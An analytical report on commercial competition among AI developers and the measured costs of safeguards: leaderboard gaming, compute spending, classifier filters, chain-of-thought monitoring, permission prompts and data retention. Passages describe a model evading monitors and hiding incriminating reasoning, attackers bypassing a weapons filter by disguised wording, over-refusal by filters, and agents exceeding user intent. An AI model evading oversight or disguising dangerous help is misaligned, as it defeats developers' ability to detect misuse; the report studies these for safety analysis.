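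Many customers kept using familiar models. In any month, more than half of companies used a single model. The share that used several grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still had more than 90% of their usage on one model. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work between models.

New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mainly from older versions of Sonnet. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately reducing the use of other models, so they probably attracted new work. If most new models are like these, losing first place harms a developer less than you would expect from the seven-week figure. Failing to win new customers and new kinds of work would be a bigger problem.

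The price data give more direct evidence that closed developers mostly competed in 2025 by offering a better model at the same price. Weighted by usage, the price of a closed model changed in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, which many companies can host and sell. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and their successors often cost about the same. For example, Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

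Demirer and colleagues also estimated a price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 10%. Such a cut leaves revenue almost unchanged, but the seller must process more tokens. This could explain why developers prefer to improve their models rather than cut prices. However, the estimate comes from price differences between companies selling the same model, so it may not hold for a developer that is the only seller of its model. Sellers may also have set prices in response to demand, which could bias the estimate.

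OpenRouter has an unusual customer base of mostly small, young software businesses, and almost half of its recent usage was for programming. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that the platform handles just under 1% of the market for running models. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, so companies that connect directly to one developer probably switch less. Azure's customers include more established companies, but Azure didn't sell Anthropic's or Google's models during the study, so moves to those models can't appear in its records.

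### The shift to cheaper models

OpenRouter usage has since shifted considerably towards Chinese models. Their share rose from about 1% in November 2024 to about 15% a year later, according to a study by the platform and the investment company a16z, summarised in UDN's *日媒：中國開源AI模型崛起 全球市占率15%*. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, their share was about 48%, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

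In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Fortune (2026) reported that US start-ups and some of the largest US companies were quietly using Chinese models. A million input tokens cost as little as $0.15 from DeepSeek, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Low prices alone don't explain why customers chose these models, because open-weight models were already far cheaper in 2025. Cheap models have probably also become good enough for more kinds of work.

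Reports give different figures for the same week. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for US ones, out of a total of 172 trillion. That would put the US share at 11% and leave almost 40% of tokens unassigned to either country. The US figure probably leaves out many models, since The Dong-A Ilbo gives OpenAI alone a share of 18.6%.

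A model can also process more tokens than a rival and earn less money. According to Global Times, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens that week and Claude Opus 5.5 processed 5 trillion. If all of them had been input tokens at the prices above, DeepSeek's model would have earned about $6 million and Anthropic's about $20 million. The real amounts differ because output costs more and repeated input costs less. Still, the comparison fits the pattern on Vercel, where open models handled most of the text but Anthropic received most of the spending.

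Developers therefore compete on both capability and price. Customers with hard tasks pay far more for a model near the frontier, which rewards capability research. Those with routine tasks buy cheap models, so developers have to cut the computing power used per answer to keep these customers. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that US companies have responded with cheaper models of their own. A safeguard with a fixed cost per answer takes a much larger share of the price of a cheap model than of an expensive one.

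### When developers compete on the scoreboard

Customers and investors use test scores to make decisions, so developers have reason to improve the scores themselves. One of the best-known rankings is the Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where visitors vote between two unnamed models, as on compar:IA, and the operator turns the votes into ratings. According to *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a summary of Arena data by the bank MUFG, the difference between first and tenth place is often not statistically significant. A few rating points can therefore move a model several places.

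A developer can gain those points by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose every version has a true rating of 1,400, but each measured rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. A single version's measured rating would average 1,400. With two versions, the better result is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the better result is therefore 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, or 5 points, too high.

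Real errors vary more smoothly. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best result is inflated as follows:

| Equally good versions tested | Average rating of the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,406 |
| 5 | 1,412 |
| 10 | 1,415 |
| 27 | 1,420 |

A model with a 20-point advantage on the Arena's scale wins about 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, and the developer in this example gains that advantage without improving anything.

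The number of versions in the last row comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. They argued that a few large developers could test many versions and withhold the scores they didn't like. To see how much ratings vary by chance, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

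They also found that developers had unequal access to the Arena's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which trains models that compete in the ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best score.

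In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't download. The version Meta released came 32nd when the Arena's operator tested it. The operator changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

In reply to Singh and colleagues, the operator argued that private testing helps developers learn which version people prefer, and that a developer who chooses to submit fewer versions isn't being treated unfairly. It also said the paper overstated the advantage, because new votes after release correct a lucky score. This is a good answer to inflation by chance, since the version rated 1,420 in the example above would drift back towards 1,400 as votes came in.

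New votes don't correct for tuning. If a developer trains some versions to be friendlier or more talkative and voters like that, the version it chooses will keep its high rating even if it is no better at fixing code. That version may also be less honest, as some of El and Zou's models became when trained to win over an audience. Meta's experimental version was an example of tuning, and revealing it took a comparison with the publicly available version rather than more votes.

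Some short leads may therefore reflect differences in how developers prepared for the tests. Epoch's index is harder to distort because it draws on many benchmarks, though Epoch's concern about open-weight models and public tests shows that the index isn't immune. Usage is better evidence that customers value a model, but developers can influence usage too. Some offer models free for a time on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues had to remove this usage from parts of their analysis.

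### Whether customers pay for safety

If customers preferred safer models, competition would push developers towards safety, as Askell and colleagues hoped. The usage studies can't show whether customers do. Demirer and colleagues had data on price, speed, test scores and how long providers keep customers' data, but not on whether a model refuses dangerous requests or how thoroughly its developer tested it.

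Surveys give some support to the idea. The market research company IDC found that European firms put security, compliance and performance ahead of cost, according to the columnist Fong in *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment*. But these are stated priorities, and a manager loses nothing by saying in a survey that security comes first. Security and compliance also mainly protect the buyer, by preventing data leaks and regulatory fines. A company could care a great deal about both without caring whether the same model helps a stranger make a weapon.

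The growth of Chinese open-weight models is evidence to the contrary. NDTV reports that Anthropic and others have warned about weak safeguards and cyber risks in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Usage of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose anyway. Buyers may not have believed the warnings, which came partly from competitors, or they may have thought the danger would fall on someone else. The warnings may still have put some customers off, since we don't know how fast usage would have grown without them.

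Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company and charges high prices. UDN cites an estimate that Anthropic's most advanced model costs 20 to 50 times as much as new models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi for the same tasks. Customers could be paying some of that difference for safety, but Anthropic's models have also been among the most capable, and customers would pay more for that alone. To separate the effects of safety and capability, researchers could ask buyers to choose between hypothetical products that differ in price, capability and safety record. They could also track a developer's sales after it discloses a serious safety failure and compare them with sales of similar models from other developers.

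The word "safe" can also mean different things to a buyer and to the public. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said financial incentives favour speed, and notes that some people see open-weight models as a safer alternative to closed ones. They could be safer for a bank, which can run such a model on its own computers, keep its data private and not worry that the developer will withdraw the service. But a criminal can use the same published parameters to run the model with its safeguards removed.

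## Records of outages, usage limits and spending on computing power

Customers cannot use even the best model when it is offline or they have reached their usage limit. Developers publish some records of how well their services run, though these leave out much of what users experience. Anthropic's accounts show how much the company spends on computing power and roughly how it divides that power between customers and research.

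### What an uptime figure counts

Most large developers have a public status page that lists incidents and gives a separate uptime figure for each product, such as the chat app and the programming interface that other companies' software connects to. The developer decides when an incident began and how serious it was.

Reported uptime also depends on the formula used. Atlassian's Statuspage software, which Anthropic has used for its status page, counts a major outage in full, a partial outage at 30% of its length, and "degraded performance" not at all. Suppose a service has two hours of major outage, ten hours of partial outage and 20 hours of slow answers over 90 days. The formula counts five hours of downtime out of 2,160, for an uptime of 99.8%. Counting all 32 hours would give 98.5%.

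Two of OpenAI's best-documented outages came from changes to its own systems, not a surge in demand. In December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the system that manages OpenAI's servers, disrupting ChatGPT and the programming interface for more than four hours. OpenAI had tested the software on a smaller group of servers, where it caused no problems. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of the company's AI servers from the network.

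Outages are weak evidence of competitive pressure. A company in a hurry to beat its rivals might test server updates less carefully, but a monopolist also has to update its servers, and that can cause outages too. A shortage of chips is more likely to cause slow answers and tighter usage limits, which uptime figures mostly leave out.

### Limits, queues and paid speed

In March 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator became so popular that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's chips were "melting" and announced temporary limits. A few days later, he warned users to expect delays to new releases and slow service at times while OpenAI dealt with the shortage of computing power.

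Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025, on top of limits that reset every five hours. It told subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with its mid-range model, Sonnet 4, and 24 to 40 hours with the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so only someone running more than one copy of Sonnet at once could reach the Sonnet limit. Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said some people had been running its programming tool day and night, and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan.

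Developers also ration capacity by price. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 at normal speed, $5 for customers who accepted slower answers and occasional rejected requests, and $20 for priority processing. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produced text up to 2.5 times as quickly for six times the normal price, or 15 cents instead of 2.5 cents for a 1,000-token answer.

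Some customers will therefore pay a lot for speed, and a safeguard that adds a noticeable delay would make the fast service less valuable to them. The same safeguard would matter much less to customers who have already accepted a wait in return for a lower price. A developer could run slower, more thorough checks on the cheap service, but people planning to misuse a model could pay for the fast one.

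### When answers get worse but the service stays up

Engineers constantly change how they run a model to spread the load across servers or produce answers faster. These changes can make the answers worse even when the model itself stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three faults of this kind.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool during this period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

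The second fault came from a setting meant to make the system run faster. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens without sorting all of them. A hidden error in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips sometimes made the shortcut return the wrong tokens, depending on how many requests the chip was processing together. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

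Anthropic's routine tests missed these problems, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults affected different chips at different rates, so users' complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic said it would test answer quality continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders would find hard to verify.

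None of this shows that competition made Anthropic careless, and its switch to the slower, exact method is slight evidence that developers don't always put speed first. But the faults do reveal a weakness in pre-deployment testing. If a developer tests a model on one set of servers and then changes how it runs, the results may not apply to the system customers use. The faults in the post-mortem made answers worse, and a similar error could make a model less reliable at refusing dangerous requests.

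### How much Anthropic spends

Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from press reports of the two filings, including NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

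| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 200% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its computing costs were 300% higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But in the third quarter, Anthropic spent more on computing than in the previous six months, and its revenue per dollar spent on computing fell to about $1.71, from $2.08 in the second quarter.

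The main reason was that Anthropic rented computing power at short notice. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. It accounted for about half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

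A developer can sometimes get more chips within months if it is willing to pay for them. But the extra capacity did not end the shortage, and The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near future.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, drew attention to the fall in quarterly revenue growth, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic may have lacked the chips to serve more customers, or some customers may have chosen cheaper rivals, but total revenue doesn't show which.

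Prices suggest that rivals had some influence. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in September that its new Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A monopolist short of chips could have raised its prices until demand matched its capacity. However, part of the saving came from greater efficiency, which lets the same chips serve more people. That would help relieve the shortage, so a monopolist might offer cheaper tasks too.

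### Who gets the computing power

Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers. Serving those customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27% of the $8.95 billion total. The 27% is an upper limit, presumably because the $2.38 billion includes some costs besides computing power.

The 73% also included free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates used up to $640 million, or about 7% of the total. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, so the company's own use may be considerable. Some of the 66% also paid for safety work.

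The difference matters for Gan's 64% threshold, above which extra computing power for safety should always come from capability research. The 73% figure is well above it, but 66% is only just above it. If Anthropic's own use and its safety work together accounted for more than about two percentage points of the 66%, capability research would fall below the threshold. But 66% is a minimum, so the true share could be higher.

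Anthropic appears to have given up sales to build better models. Paying customers' share of its computing spending fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, while it had more demand than it could meet. Each dollar spent on serving them brought in almost $7 of revenue, though the next dollar would probably have earned less, and Anthropic also pays fees to the companies that resell its models. Moving a tenth of its other computing spending to paying customers would have raised spending on their service by 28%.

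A race over performance would lead developers to shift chips from serving customers to research, but a monopolist would also do this if it expected better models to earn far more next year. Efficiency may also explain part of the shift, since a developer that can answer the same questions with half the chips can reduce customers' share of chips without reducing their service.

Anthropic could have moved at least some of the chips, since it calls its shared pool of computing power "fungible" in its filing. But, as Gan notes, it also warns there that some leased equipment may not suit its needs. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

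### Contracts that outlast a model

In 2026, Anthropic announced a large purchase of chips from Google and Broadcom, which it called its largest computing commitment to date (Anthropic, 2026). Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company was building capacity to serve its growing customer base and to let Claude "define the frontier of AI development".

By November, Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed amount.

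Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, found that about 80% of the $518 billion committed at that stage could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use.

According to The Tribune, about $447.5 billion of the later total is due before December 2030. That is an average of about $9 billion a month, compared with third-quarter revenue of less than $6 billion a month. Payments will be lower at first because the suppliers deliver the chips gradually. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months, it would still owe these payments but would earn nothing from that model during the delay. Long contracts therefore make delay more costly, even for a company that signed them to solve a shortage.

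Once Anthropic has to pay for a chip regardless of how it is used, running a safety experiment on that chip adds no rent. The company gives up only what it could have earned or learned from another use. If demand turned out lower than expected, safety researchers could use the idle chips at little cost. During a shortage, however, every chip has a profitable alternative use.

Anthropic's most flexible large contract is with a direct competitor. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, the arrangement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with the right to cancel starting in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

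This flexibility would help Anthropic reduce its costs if it decided to slow down, but a rival could also withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with computing power while developing their own models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests, CNA reported. A developer in this position might keep spare capacity in case a supplier cuts it off, or might buy as much as it can from every supplier.

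### OpenAI's accounts and its 20% pledge

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing, but journalists have obtained its accounts for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, but it also received a share of OpenAI's revenue, so the payments don't show exactly what OpenAI spent on chips.

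Gan cites outside estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's research share was about 60% in 2025, and the filing suggests that it rose in 2026. If the estimates are right, the share of computing spending that went to serving customers grew at OpenAI and shrank at Anthropic. ChatGPT's very large number of free users could explain much of the difference. Competition may therefore favour performance at one company and availability at another, depending on their customers.

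In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so the promised share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its stock every year, it would have 800 by 2026, and the promised 20 units would be 2.5% of the total. The pledge also didn't make clear whether the safety team would have the full 20% throughout the four years or would receive that amount spread over the period.

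The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

These accounts suggest that safety research lost out to other uses when computing power was scarce, but the reason is less clear. Managers might have refused the requests because OpenAI was competing with Google and Anthropic, because Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, or because they doubted the value of the research. The pledge had no schedule or public reporting, so outsiders couldn't see the shortfall while it was happening.

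### Safety spending is not a line in the accounts

Anthropic's accounts divide spending by business function. Its safety research is probably part of research and development, along with work on making models more capable. The cost of running a safety filter on a paying customer's request probably falls under the cost of serving customers. So Anthropic's spending on safety can't be worked out from either the 27% that went to serving paying customers or the 73% that went elsewhere.

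If a developer did publish its safety spending in dollars, the figure could still mislead. Suppose Anthropic had spent 5% of its computing budget on safety in the first half of 2025 and 2.5% a year later. The amount would have risen from $117 million to $224 million, so the company could truthfully say it had almost doubled its safety spending, even though safety's share of the computing budget had halved. Chips had also become more productive by then, so the second amount might have bought much more than twice as much research. Whether that was enough would depend on how quickly the dangers had grown.

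For the same reason, nobody can tell from the accounts whether Anthropic spends at least a third of its AI research budget on safety and ethical use. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for developers to spend that much. A third of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware attributes to training, research and internal use would be almost $2 billion for the first half of 2026. To check Anthropic's safety spending, an auditor would need records of what each large computing job was for, and a rule for classifying research that makes a model both safer and more capable.

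## Measured costs of safeguards in delay, computing power and refusals

Competition can only erode safeguards that take up chips, slow answers or drive away customers. Company accounts don't show what safety costs overall, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for several individual safeguards. Nearly all the figures come from the developers' own staff, who also chose what to publish. The cost of testing time is harder to estimate, and most of the evidence about it comes from individual releases.

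### Filters on dangerous requests

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Anthropic's researchers, describes a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter used two extra language models, called classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the main model wrote it. According to the paper, the filter added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the main model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

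A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks had made the filter less practical in real products. They are also Anthropic researchers, so their account is fairly direct evidence that such drawbacks affect whether a developer uses a safeguard.

Attackers had got past the old filter by having Claude disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers' first change was to have a single classifier read the request and the answer together. This stopped more attacks but used 50% more computing power than the old filter.

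They then had a smaller classifier screen all the traffic and refer about 10% of it to a larger one for a decision. The small classifier could be oversensitive because a referral didn't block anything. This, together with newer models and more efficient software, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4.

The largest saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates while writing. A probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate model with four billion parameters. In the final system, the probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier.

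| Filter | Computing cost (old filter = 100) | Approximate share of the main model's cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, with separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 24% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 7% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

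The third column is based on the assumption that the old filter used 23.7% as much computing power as the main model, as it did in 2025. The column is only a rough guide because the filters protected different versions of Claude.

Anthropic saved this computing power without weakening protection. People it paid to attack the filters found about a quarter as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the final system as in the old one, although that result rests on a single weakness in 198,000 attempts.

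Refusals fell by less than the published figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 figure came from a small sample and counted conversations instead of single requests. When they measured a filter of the old type themselves, it refused 0.073% of requests, so refusals fell by about a third on a like-for-like comparison. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions, which used far more computing power.

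A filter that refuses an average of one in 2,000 requests can still be a nuisance to some customers. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. If biologists made 1% of all requests but received half of the refusals, the filter would block 2.5% of their requests. A developer could lose those customers to a competitor even if other customers rarely noticed the filter.

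### A hundred million requests a day

Suppose a service answers 100 million requests a day at a cost of one cent each. The 2025 filter would add just under a quarter of a cent per request, or $237,000 a day and about $87 million a year. The 2026 filter, at 0.8% of the main model's cost, would add about $8,300 a day, or $3 million a year.

At the published rates, refusals would fall from 380,000 to 50,000 a day. At the old filter's later rate of 0.073%, the starting figure would be 73,000. Some of the people refused were asking for something dangerous.

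The 2025 filter could also slow the service. If a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80, running the filter on the same chips would cut its capacity to about 81. By the queueing formula, the average response time would rise from 0.05 to 1.2 seconds. With the 2026 filter, it would be 0.052 seconds.

A developer short of chips therefore had a strong commercial reason to switch off the 2025 filter or limit it to its most dangerous models, but would gain almost nothing by switching off the 2026 filter.

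### The price of readable reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can use a second model to check this text for signs of cheating or deception. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), checking the reasoning works much better than checking only actions and final answers, and tends to work better when the model reasons for longer.

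*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's post, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of cases with a certain behaviour that the monitor detects by the share of cases without that behaviour that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25.

OpenAI then tested whether a developer could raise the score by using more computing power. It trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, and gave them all the same further training in maths, science and programming. It let each model reason for different lengths of time and compared models that did equally well on standard tests. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The small model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more computing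 power in total.

Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem. A smaller model uses 4 units per token but needs 4,000 tokens to reach an equally good solution, so it uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000. Even if it writes twice as fast, at 100 tokens a second instead of 50, the customer waits 40 seconds instead of 20. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, although it acknowledged that developers might have to consider it.

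"Monitorability tax" is OpenAI's term for what a developer gives up to make monitoring easier. It includes the extra computing power and the better answer that the same computing power could have produced. In the example, a developer willing to use 16,000 units could let the large model reason for 1,600 tokens and would probably get a slightly better answer than the small model's.

OpenAI describes the loss of capability as slight and the gain in monitorability as large. Both estimates are uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model in the series didn't fit the pattern. Even a slight loss could matter commercially, since a model can rank first on Epoch AI's index by only half a point.

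Competition on speed and price also gives developers a reason to train their models to reason briefly, which works against readable reasoning. Guan and colleagues list penalties on long reasoning among the practices that could make models harder to monitor. They also found that developers can get more to check, using less computing power, by asking the model follow-up questions about what it did. Developers can save these questions for suspicious cases, but OpenAI considers the results preliminary.

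### What OpenAI reported about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. In the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower scores at most output lengths, so the drop can't be explained just by Astra writing less.

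OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, such as running code or browsing the web. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give an amount. The monitoring is much broader than Anthropic's weapons filter because an agent can misbehave during any kind of task. OpenAI released Astra with extra monitoring despite the decline in monitorability, so it evidently didn't treat readable reasoning as a condition of release.

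A more efficient design could make the tax larger. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run calculations through the same layers several times before writing a token. More of the work can then happen without appearing in the written reasoning. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other developers would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. They were not necessarily worried about its effect on Astra itself.

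Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Kokotajlo argued that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. If the technique makes models cheaper to run, a developer that avoids it to keep reasoning readable will have higher costs than its rivals. So far this is a prediction about what rivals will do.

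### Asking permission

Developers of AI agents can require a person to approve each risky action. This safeguard uses almost no computing power, but it takes up the customer's time. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. This meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

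Answering 200 approval requests a day at 10 seconds each would take 33 minutes. The agent also sits idle whenever the person is away from the screen. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's engineer says he doesn't want to "click approve all the time".

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the share at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users also avoided the requests altogether by starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

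To test how much protection permission requests gave, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences than real customers would.

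Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August. Anthropic said that teams using auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may also have been the most eager to adopt it. The check uses a few extra tokens for each action it reviews. Anthropic charged subscribers for these tokens until August and now pays for them itself.

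Making the check block fewer harmless actions also reduced protection. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first had blocked cut the wrongly blocked share to 0.4%, but raised the missed share to 17%. Both miss rates are imprecise because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of Claude overstepping in this way.

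Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. It is probably safer and more convenient for the many who accept approval requests without reviewing them or turn the requests off. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to reduce these requests, but a monopolist would also have wanted its agent to work for hours without interruption.

### Keeping customers' data

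Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, because an attacker can divide a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days so that it could detect such patterns. It promised not to train on the data and says it records all human access in a log that its reviewers can't alter.

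Many businesses had expected Anthropic to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why regulated customers in particular objected. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change contracts. Some companies must also follow rules that strictly limit who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents.

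Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus discusses Fable's data retention problems. He mentions retention, customers' dislike of some Opus models and competition from Astra when discussing Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a separate report in which Anthropic had acknowledged that the retention rule would "be unpopular" and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

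In August, OpenAI announced a way for customers to use its models without the company retaining their data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it would let business customers store the 30 days of data themselves. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to customers' objections and notes that it followed OpenAI's announcement.

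Anthropic began rolling out an early version of the new system in November. Customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software scans it periodically. If it finds something suspicious, the customer receives the details, while Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the data. Anthropic charges nothing for the system and expects customers' storage fees to be "immaterial". An Anthropic executive said that designing the system with more than 100 customers took hundreds of hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

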